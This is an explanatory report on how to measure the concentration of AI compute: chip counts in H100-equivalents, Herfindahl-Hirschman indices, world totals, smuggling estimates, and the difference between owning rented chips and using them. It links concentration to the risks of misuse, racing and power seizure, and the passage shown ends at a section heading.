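# Concentration of AI compute: how to measure it and what it implies for catastrophic risk

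## What is AI compute, and why ask who controls it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. It is concentrated when a few companies or states hold most of it. The subject draws on economics, where authorities have long measured market concentration, and on AI governance, where the concern is less about prices than about who could do serious harm with the most capable systems. Compute matters because progress in AI has depended on it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. A developer cannot train such a model without owning or renting a very large number of chips.

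### Chips, data centres and their uses

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, performs many simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates, among other things, how many such chips exist and who has them. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era to that step.

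No single chip can train a frontier model, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one system. They keep clusters in data centres, which are large industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Major sites range from below 50 megawatts, enough for a small city, to above 1,000, according to Epoch AI. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and cost $32 billion.

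Compute has three main uses: research, training and inference. Research covers experiments to find out what works, generating synthetic data, and training models that the developer never releases. Training, in the narrow sense, is the final run that produces the finished model. Inference is running that model, mostly to answer customers. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final run is only the last step of a long and expensive process, so its cost understates the cost of developing a model. Each inference request takes little compute, but Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the other two uses combined.

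A developer with operational control over its chips can move them from one use to another, so the size of its whole fleet is a better guide to what it could do than the size of its largest training run.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much. Epoch AI's usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the conversion:

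H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means 8-bit operations per second. Arithmetic on such short, low-precision numbers is fast, and the major developers now use it widely. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, about two thirds of an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the roughly 700,000 on Amazon's Indiana campus as 470,000 H100e.

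These are rated speeds. How much work a chip does in practice also depends on its memory and on how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, so its actual performance can differ greatly from its rating. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's rated compute grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times. H100e is a reasonable unit for comparing whole fleets but too coarse for fine distinctions, since two owners with equal H100e may be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

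### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is the amount that exists on a given date, and the flow is the amount buyers add over a period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold a cumulative 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year, though not all of these chips were running yet. The flow in the fourth quarter was therefore about 4 million. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

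Shares of AI compute can change quickly when the total grows this fast. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of it was new at the end of the year. A company that started such a year with nothing and bought half of the additions would finish with a third of the total. An owner that started with 30% and kept all its chips but bought no more would fall to 10%. Predicting concentration therefore requires looking at orders and construction as well as the present stock.

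Spending is a flow too, but it does not always add to the spender's stock. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It rents most of the compute it uses, which means paying for time on chips that someone else owns.

### Who takes part

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of AI compute. Most of them send their designs to a factory owned by another company, nearly always Taiwan's TSMC.

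The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data-centre businesses: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that together they owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All except Meta rent some of their compute to other companies. The hyperscalers also use chips for their own AI research and for ordinary products, such as systems that choose which advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not identify which of these uses is the largest. Smaller cloud companies, of which CoreWeave is the best known, also rent out compute. Microsoft rents chips from some of them and rents those chips out to its own customers.

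Among the frontier developers, which build the most capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with huge fleets of chips but must share them with the rest of the business. Unlike the others, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX) initially owned most of the chips it used. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

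Governments mostly influence who has AI compute rather than holding it themselves. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Sastry and colleagues describe subsidies for chip manufacturing in America and Europe as well as public computing facilities for researchers. Analysts also add up the chips located in a country or owned by its companies, but these national totals don't measure how much compute the government holds. For example, the chips in Epoch AI's category for China belong to Chinese companies of all kinds.

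Google designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else, rents some to Anthropic, runs a frontier developer and rents extra capacity from SpaceX. Its share of the world's compute therefore depends on whether we count the compute it owns or the compute it uses. An actor's owner share is the part of the total that it owns, whoever uses it. Its user share is the part that it uses for its own research, training and inference, whoever owns it. Control, the power to decide what a chip is used for and to deny it to others, can lie with the owner, with the user or partly with each.

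### Shares, ratios and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A market share is one participant's percentage of a total, and for compute the choice of total is disputed. Economists long relied on the concentration ratio to describe a whole market in one number. It is the combined share of the largest few firms, most often four. Weinstock (1982) showed in *Using the Herfindahl Index to Measure Concentration* that this ratio ignores how the combined share is divided among those firms. Four firms with 20% each have a combined share of 80%, and so do four firms with 55%, 20%, 4% and 1%, although one of them is much larger than the others.

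The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ to sₙ are the percentage shares of all n participants. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. In Weinstock's two markets the four leading firms contribute 1,600 points in the even case and 3,442 in the lopsided one. The index runs from near 0, for a great many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* works through a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%:

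30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

An HHI is easier to interpret as a number of equal-sized firms. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number that would produce the same score, an interpretation that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits to Adelman's 1969 work. Four equal firms score 2,500. The market in the example scores 2,600, which is equivalent to 10,000 ÷ 2,600, or about 3.8 firms, slightly under four because its firms are not quite equal.

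Calculating the HHI requires each participant's share, which data on compute seldom provide. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to a category of other owners that it cannot break down. In such cases, Akimitsu keeps the unnamed participants in the total but leaves their squared shares out of the sum, which gives a lower bound on the true HHI.

### Why compute, rather than data or talent

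AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a monopoly of any of these could matter. Governance research has concentrated on compute largely for reasons that Sastry and colleagues set out in February 2024. They rated each input on four properties:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
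| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, but there are concrete reasons for them. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of power; 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is excludable because two users cannot use the same chip capacity at the same time, and because whoever has the chip can disconnect it. By contrast, a published algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications, whereas there is no real equivalent for measuring a research team's talent. Few companies can supply these chips, and Akimitsu's figures for 2026 still fit this pattern. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines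 that print the most advanced chips, TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins processor to memory, and three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory.

Two of these properties seem weaker to observers without access to the data centres. An inspector inside a data centre can count its chips, but companies do not consistently publish their sales, and most of Epoch AI's estimates have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs in it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that detection would be harder if training could practically be spread over many smaller sites.

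Concentrated supply is also different from concentrated holding. Nvidia could in principle sell its chips to thousands of equal-sized buyers, and the supply chain would be just as narrow. The two are linked by excludability, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it. A large holding therefore brings power over others as well as computing capacity, and Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the dangers of governing AI through compute.

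### Three risks

Three catastrophic risks give the question of control its weight:

- **Misuse:** someone uses a powerful AI system to cause mass harm, for example by designing a new pathogen.
- **Racing:** developers who fear that a rival will get ahead skimp on safety in order to move faster.
- **Power seizure:** a small group uses AI to take illegitimate control over a state or over society.

Concentration may raise some of these risks and lower others. If fewer actors hold large amounts of compute, there are fewer places where large-scale misuse could start, but also fewer rivals able to resist a group that tries to seize power. The effect on racing is unclear, because a developer far ahead might use its lead to take more care or to make sure rivals can't catch up.

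Two divisions of compute can have almost the same HHI but differ in how many actors can carry out a dangerous task and how far ahead the largest actor is. If four actors divide 100 units of compute 30, 30, 20 and 20, the HHI is 2,600. If they divide it 34, 22, 22 and 22, the HHI is 2,608. If a dangerous task needs 25 units, two actors can carry it out under the first division, and they have equal amounts of compute. Under the second, only one actor can, and it has 12 units more than any other.

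## What total should a share of AI compute be measured against?

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so calculating a company's share of AI compute requires estimating the world total first. That means deciding which chips to count, how to add up different kinds of chips, whether to count a chip from the day it is sold or the day it starts working, and whether to include chips that aren't used for frontier AI. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 9% of the total under one reasonable set of choices and 28% under another.

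### How Epoch AI builds its world total

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute, and it reports revenue every quarter but not unit sales. Epoch AI therefore estimates unit sales using Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. It splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using Nvidia executives' comments on each quarter's results, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price that it pieces together from press reports and analysts.

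The assumed price per chip is a large source of error. Epoch AI's method attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and the later H200). That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check by disclosing sales outside China of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only 2%, but because a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the gap is 7% in H100e (11.6 million from Huang's figures and 10.7 million from the model). Part of that gap may not be real, since Nvidia also sells slower Blackwell versions that the model does not separate out.

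For the other chip designers there is less to go on. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and production. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides it by an estimated price:

price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's profit margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at a 50% margin, so the lower margin implies 25% more chips for the same revenue. The estimate for Amazon relies mainly on the company's February 2026 statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside estimates that differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is much more detailed, and suggests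 that the government figure may exclude chips made with imported parts.

Epoch AI's corrections give some idea of how wrong such estimates can be. In January 2026, it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, though the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%. The main reason was that experts said Google moves to new TPU models faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Two months later, it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of Amazon's statement. In April, it discovered that its ownership data had counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the total by 5%. The corrections change the world total less than they change its parts. The Trainium2 correction lowered the total by less than 4%, but it lowered the count of Amazon's main chip by 44%.

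### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Epoch AI warns against naively comparing two owners' confidence intervals. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 16 million H100e, and we know that company A bought 12% of them and company B bought 10%. A then has between 1.2 and 1.92 million, and B has between 1 and 1.6 million. The intervals overlap, but A has 20% more than B whatever the total is. Any error in the estimate of Nvidia's sales changes both companies' figures by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio between them.

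For the same reason, we cannot get the low end of the range for an owner's share by dividing the lowest estimate of its holding by the highest estimate of the world total. If the true total is higher, the owner's holding is probably higher too.

The owners' percentages are also uncertain, and one owner's may be too high while another's is too low. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates for the five hyperscalers to fit Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. If it has given Microsoft too much of that half, it has probably given another hyperscaler too little, and the true difference between them is smaller than estimated.

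An overlap between two estimates' intervals is more meaningful when the estimates come from unrelated evidence. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI comes from the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres, while its estimate for Google DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips internally. The intervals are 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for DeepMind, so either could have had more compute at the end of 2025.

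### Which chips count

Errors in counting old chips probably change the total only slightly. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and they don't subtract retired chips. But only about a third of the stock at the end of 2025 was more than a year old. If a tenth of those older chips had been retired, the total would be about 3% too high.

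The total also omits chips from smaller designers, such as Intel and Cerebras, and those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks these probably add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The total leaves out gaming chips too. Some people run AI models on gaming chips, but these chips are poorly suited to large AI workloads, and data-centre products bring in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue.

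Whether to count unsold chips depends on what the share is meant to measure. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales. Epoch AI excludes it, which makes sense when measuring the compute customers can use. A measure of who decides where compute goes next would count it in Nvidia's share.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to a server maker or a cloud company. What smuggling changes is who has them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

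- **Diversion:** Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduces this for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result is about 530,000.
- **Resale:** Journalists have interviewed dealers in China's grey market. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by their likely yearly sales, and adding something for buyers who smuggle chips without a dealer, gives about 700,000.

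The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, though they use some of the same cases. The detection rate is the weakest input because it is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000 H100e, but well within Epoch AI's interval.

Epoch AI's charts of chip owners show smuggled chips only if the reader switches on a separate category for them. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies had about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 710,000 came from Huawei and 400,000 from Nvidia's sales through official channels. That is just over 5% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding the central estimate for smuggling raises the share to about 9%, with an uncertainty interval of 7% to 14%.

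### How to add up unlike chips

Epoch AI notes that basing the H100e on 16-bit instead of 8-bit speed would seldom change the comparison between chips, because most run about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long. A comparison between countries shows that it sometimes does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives totals for the systems in its dataset in both units:

| Location | 16-bit speed (operations per second) | H100e |
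|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 0.56 × 10²⁰ | 50,000 |

The American systems are 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic but 7.7 times as fast in H100e. Measuring in 8-bit nearly doubles the American speed but raises the Chinese speed by only about 15%. The Chinese speed probably rises so little because many Chinese systems use chips with no faster 8-bit mode, or because their owners report only a 16-bit figure. The paper uses 16-bit speed for its main results because developers have only recently begun to train models in 8-bit, so counting the 8-bit speed of older machines would exaggerate what they could do at the time.

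Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, can matter more for inference than operations per second. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with export controls. It does about a seventh as many operations per second as the H100, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that it performs about as well on some inference tasks because its bandwidth is high. China imported H20s totaling about 220,000 H100e, or roughly 1.5 million chips. On those tasks, they could do the work of about 1.5 million H100s, more than the 1.1 million H100e that China officially holds in total. The paper recommends comparing operations per second for training and bandwidth for inference.

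Companies sometimes disclose their electrical power capacity, but a share of power understates the compute of a company with new hardware because newer chips do more computation per watt. Based on the specifications Epoch AI uses, a megawatt runs about 690 H100e of Hopper chips or 1,210 H100e of Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI but only 68% as many H100e.

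Power figures also differ in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of all the chips it tracked at over 10 gigawatts, counting only the chips themselves. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but that figure probably covers servers and networking equipment as well. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so dividing one figure by the other gives almost a fifth when OpenAI's true share is probably closer to a tenth.

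Spending is the least suitable unit for measuring capacity. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI cites, or about $6,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's customers have paid around $25,000 for an H100. So a company that designs its own chips will have a much smaller share of world spending than of world compute.

### Sold or running

A chip can't be used until it has been built into a server, installed in a data centre and connected to power. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers to a server maker, well before these steps are complete. The delay matters because the stock is growing quickly. Of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, 40% had been sold in the previous six months.

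Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two possible delays. If chips take one quarter to start running, the compute in operation at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, or 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it is 12 million. OpenAI's 1.743 million H100e is then a very different share of the total:

| Total at the end of 2025 | Size (H100e) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
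| All chips sold | 20 million | 8.7% |
| Chips running, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 10.9% |
| Chips running, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 14.5% |

OpenAI's figure describes chips it was already using, so a total of running chips is the fairer comparison. One quarter seems a better guess than two for the delay before chips are running. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was installing large batches within weeks of getting into a building. Server assembly adds some time before installation.

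The 14.5% is probably too high even if the delay is two quarters. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's power into H100e by estimating which chips OpenAI was using, and a longer delay means fewer of the fast Blackwells had arrived. Epoch AI estimates that uncertainty about the delay alone could lower OpenAI's compute to 0.83 times the central estimate, which would be about 1.45 million H100e, or 12% of the 12 million.

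The difference grows in any index that squares shares. OpenAI contributes 76 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of compute users if its share is 8.7%, and 210 points if its share is 14.5%.

The delay between a chip's sale and its operation distorts comparisons between owners more because the data do not treat all owners alike. Epoch AI counts most companies' chips from the date of sale, but for xAI it mostly counts capacity already operating in the company's data centres. This makes xAI look slightly smaller than it would if Epoch AI counted its chips from the sale too.

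### All AI compute or only frontier compute

Much of the world's AI compute ranks advertisements, runs smaller models or supports scientific research, and has little to do with frontier models. We could instead measure OpenAI's share against the total compute that leading developers use. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e, of which OpenAI had 28%.

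This narrower total is useful for comparing current rivals, but it leaves out chips that a company could move to frontier work. Meta can move chips from its advertising systems, and a cloud company can rent its capacity to a different customer. OpenAI's share of the usable supply was therefore smaller than 28%.

It is hard to say exactly which chips are usable for frontier training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts a system only if it is on a single campus and has at least 1% of the world's leading system's performance, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100e. Both conditions are somewhat arbitrary. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses, and an owner can upgrade a cluster's slow internal network for roughly 10 to 20% of the cluster's cost. Software also affects which chips are usable. AMD's MI300X is faster than the H100 on paper, but SemiAnalysis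 found it less useful for large-scale training.

### Counting known clusters instead

Another approach is to look for the computers themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and automated web searches. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China had 15%. In Epoch AI's ownership data for December 2025, Chinese companies had a share of just over 5%. The two figures for China differ for several reasons.

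One source counts chips by location and the other by owner, but this explains little of the gap between their figures for China. Epoch AI thinks most chips that Chinese companies own are in China, and it knows of no large American-owned fleet there, so both definitions count almost the same chips as China's. The choice of definition can affect the US share, because an American company's data centre in Europe counts as European by location and American by ownership.

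The choice of date changes China's share by perhaps two percentage points. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 7 to 8% of the world total. Over the next year, the world total tripled while China's official holdings roughly doubled.

The choice of unit explains more. The 15% is a share of 16-bit speed. China has 16% of the combined 16-bit speed of the American, Chinese and European systems, but 11% of their combined H100e.

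Much of the rest probably comes from partial coverage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It includes 20 to 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which are American-owned. The paper argues that its country shares are broadly representative, partly because its coverage of China is also 10 to 20%.

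That last figure comes from a comparison with the market-research firm IDC's total for China's 16-bit computing capacity. At the end of 2024, that total was equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, well above the 500,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply. IDC may include some chips that are unsuitable for large AI systems, and smuggled chips could make up part of the difference. Even so, the comparison suggests that 5% is near the bottom of the plausible range for China.

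Partial coverage is a bigger problem when we compare companies. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's chips, about 20% of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. If Meta and Microsoft had fleets of equal size, Meta's would appear more than twice as large. For this reason, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives no company shares. A list of known clusters is more useful for finding the largest individual sites. This dataset includes a confirmed or plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs.

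### Choosing a total to fit the question

A sensible rule is to include every chip that could affect the answer, and to measure the company or country in the same way as the total. Different questions then call for different totals:

| Question | Total to use | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who could train a frontier model now? | Running chips in clusters that are large enough, including those now doing other work | Operations per second |
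| Who could run the most copies of a model? | All running AI chips, including those too slow for training | Memory bandwidth, alongside operations per second |
| Who will have the most compute next year? | Chips already sold, plus firm orders and the makers' inventory | H100e |
| What could a country use if imports stopped? | Chips on its territory, including smuggled ones | H100e and memory bandwidth |

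For a dangerous task that needs little compute, the total would have to include gaming chips. Even then, a percentage would be of little use, because what matters is how many people have enough compute for the task, and that depends on absolute amounts.

Whichever total we choose, a share should come with its date, unit and assumed installation delay. We estimate that OpenAI had about 11% of running AI compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100e and assuming that chips take one quarter to install. The range is 8 to 14% if we use the ends of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's compute, without allowing for error in the world total.

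## Who controls a rented chip?

OpenAI's 11% share is based on the chips it uses. It rents nearly all of them, so its share by ownership is close to zero. An owner and a tenant can each do things with a chip that the other cannot, and anyone estimating who controls compute has to specify which of those abilities count as control.

### Six rights over a chip

Control of a rented chip is a bundle of rights. These include the right to decide whether the chip trains a model, runs one for customers or stands idle, and the right to exclude other users. One or both parties can end or renew the contract. The data center operator can cut access and see at least some of what the chip is doing. A government may be able to commandeer the chip under law.

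Who holds these rights depends on the kind of rental. In spot rental, a customer takes whatever chips are spare, and the owner can reclaim them almost at once (Amazon gives two minutes' warning). A customer that reserves capacity commits to a stated amount, often for a year or more, but usually doesn't choose which machines supply it. A dedicated campus serves a single tenant. In a joint venture, several partners own a site together, and often one of them leases it. The usual division is roughly this:

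| Right | Spot rental | Reserved capacity | Dedicated campus | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the workload | Tenant, until the owner reclaims the chip | Tenant | Tenant | The partner that leases the site |
| Exclude other users | Owner | Tenant, up to the amount reserved | Tenant, for the whole site | The partner that leases the site |
| End or renew | Either side, at any time | Neither side during the term, except for breach | Whoever the lease names | The lessee for its lease, the partners jointly for the venture |
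| Cut access | Owner | Owner | Site operator | Site operator |
| See what runs | Owner, in part | Owner, in part | Site operator, in part | Site operator, in part |

A contract can make it expensive for an owner to cut off a tenant, but the owner can still do it. The tenant might win damages later, but by then a rival could have trained its next model. An operator can measure power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are, but it can't easily read data that the tenant has encrypted. These measurements can still be valuable to a competitor. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute.

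Joint ventures can separate ownership from use almost completely. Meta announced one in October 2025 for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%, but Meta leases the site and decides what runs there.

A financier that isn't also an owner usually holds none of these rights unless the borrower defaults. Its influence comes earlier, when it decides whether to fund the chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent chips, and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Shareholders in a developer don't necessarily have a say in how it uses compute either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling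 shares to the public, describes a class of stock that is held mainly by "strategic business partners" and carries almost no voting rights.

A state can override everyone else. The government of the country where a data centre stands can take it over or shut it down, and the government of the owner's home country can give the owner orders. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the president power to make companies put government orders for goods, services and facilities first. Governments can have such power over chips they neither own nor rent, so owner shares and user shares don't include it.

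### How Epoch AI estimates use

User shares measure who has the right to choose what the chips run. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI's AI Chip Users project estimates it for five of them, using different evidence for each.

OpenAI is the best documented, because it disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from the 2025 figure, Epoch AI first adjusts it for rounding and for a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, including cooling, rather than of the computers alone. It then divides the power among chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier, because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts and each year's additions should therefore resemble what Nvidia was selling. Finally, it divides each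 model's power by what one chip draws, including the chip's share of the surrounding equipment, to get the number of chips. OpenAI's 11% is based on the resulting total of 1.74 million H100e.

Epoch AI checks this against OpenAI's cloud bill, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Spending implies 1.64 million for the end of 2025, only 6% below the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, however, spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000. The two methods therefore give different growth rates for OpenAI's compute during 2025, with spending implying a 3.2-fold rise and power a 4.5-fold rise.

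For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make Anthropic look small, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9. It also has to estimate how much of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt. From the size of Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, it puts the Trainium2 share at about 52%. A megawatt runs about 754 H100e of Trainium2, or 977 H100e of the Nvidia and Google chips that make up the rest:

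1,380 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The Trainium2 share matters less than one might expect. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Anthropic's cloud bill raises a larger doubt. The bill was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic had about 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI. At OpenAI's cost per H100e, $6.8 billion would pay for roughly 690,000 H100e. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi could have supplied nearly that much by themselves, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips. So Anthropic probably paid less per unit of compute than OpenAI, or added much of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI suggests both explanations.

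Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are harder, because neither has to sign a public contract with its parent company. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes Gemini models served to business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's use. The other half includes recommender systems and other work that it doesn't count. In other words:

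DeepMind's use = half of Google's fleet + Gemini served through Google Cloud − other internal work

Neither of the last two terms is public. Epoch AI guesses that the internal work is larger, which puts DeepMind below half. Its central estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e. That is about 40% of the roughly 4 million that Google had running at the end of 2025, but the interval runs from 25% to 64%.

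Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. Outside analysts thought it split them about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025, before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg made frontier AI a priority. Meta also began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave late that year. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's lab is about 1 million H100e, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 million.

These two estimates describe how the parent companies divided their compute at one moment, not shares the labs are entitled to. Google could double or halve DeepMind's chips next month without breaking any contract. For most questions about control, the actor is therefore Google or Meta as a whole, with all the compute it hasn't rented out.

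### Models served through a partner's cloud

A business can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models from Anthropic, or from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which run the models on their own chips. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in the same way. Do those chips count as the developer's compute or the cloud company's?

Epoch AI uses the companies' accounts to decide whether to count the chips that run hosted models in a developer's total. Anthropic records all the revenue from its hosted models as its own and pays for the compute, so Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only a 20% share of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. In 2025, hosted models used perhaps 10% of Anthropic's compute, and those that Microsoft hosted could have added up to about 25% to OpenAI's.

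This makes the two companies look closer than they were. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Assuming Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e includes hosted models, leaving them out for both companies lowers that to about 62%. Including them for both could lower it to 55%.

The argument for including chips that a cloud company uses to sell a developer's models is that they earn the developer money, as its own inference chips do. That justifies including them in a measure of commercial reach. But the developer may be unable to move these chips to research, and Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI lacks operational control over Microsoft's. A measure of control should count them as the cloud company's, whichever company records the revenue. The commercial argument has also weakened for Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, because OpenAI has received no share of that revenue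 since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

### Colossus 1, rented to a competitor

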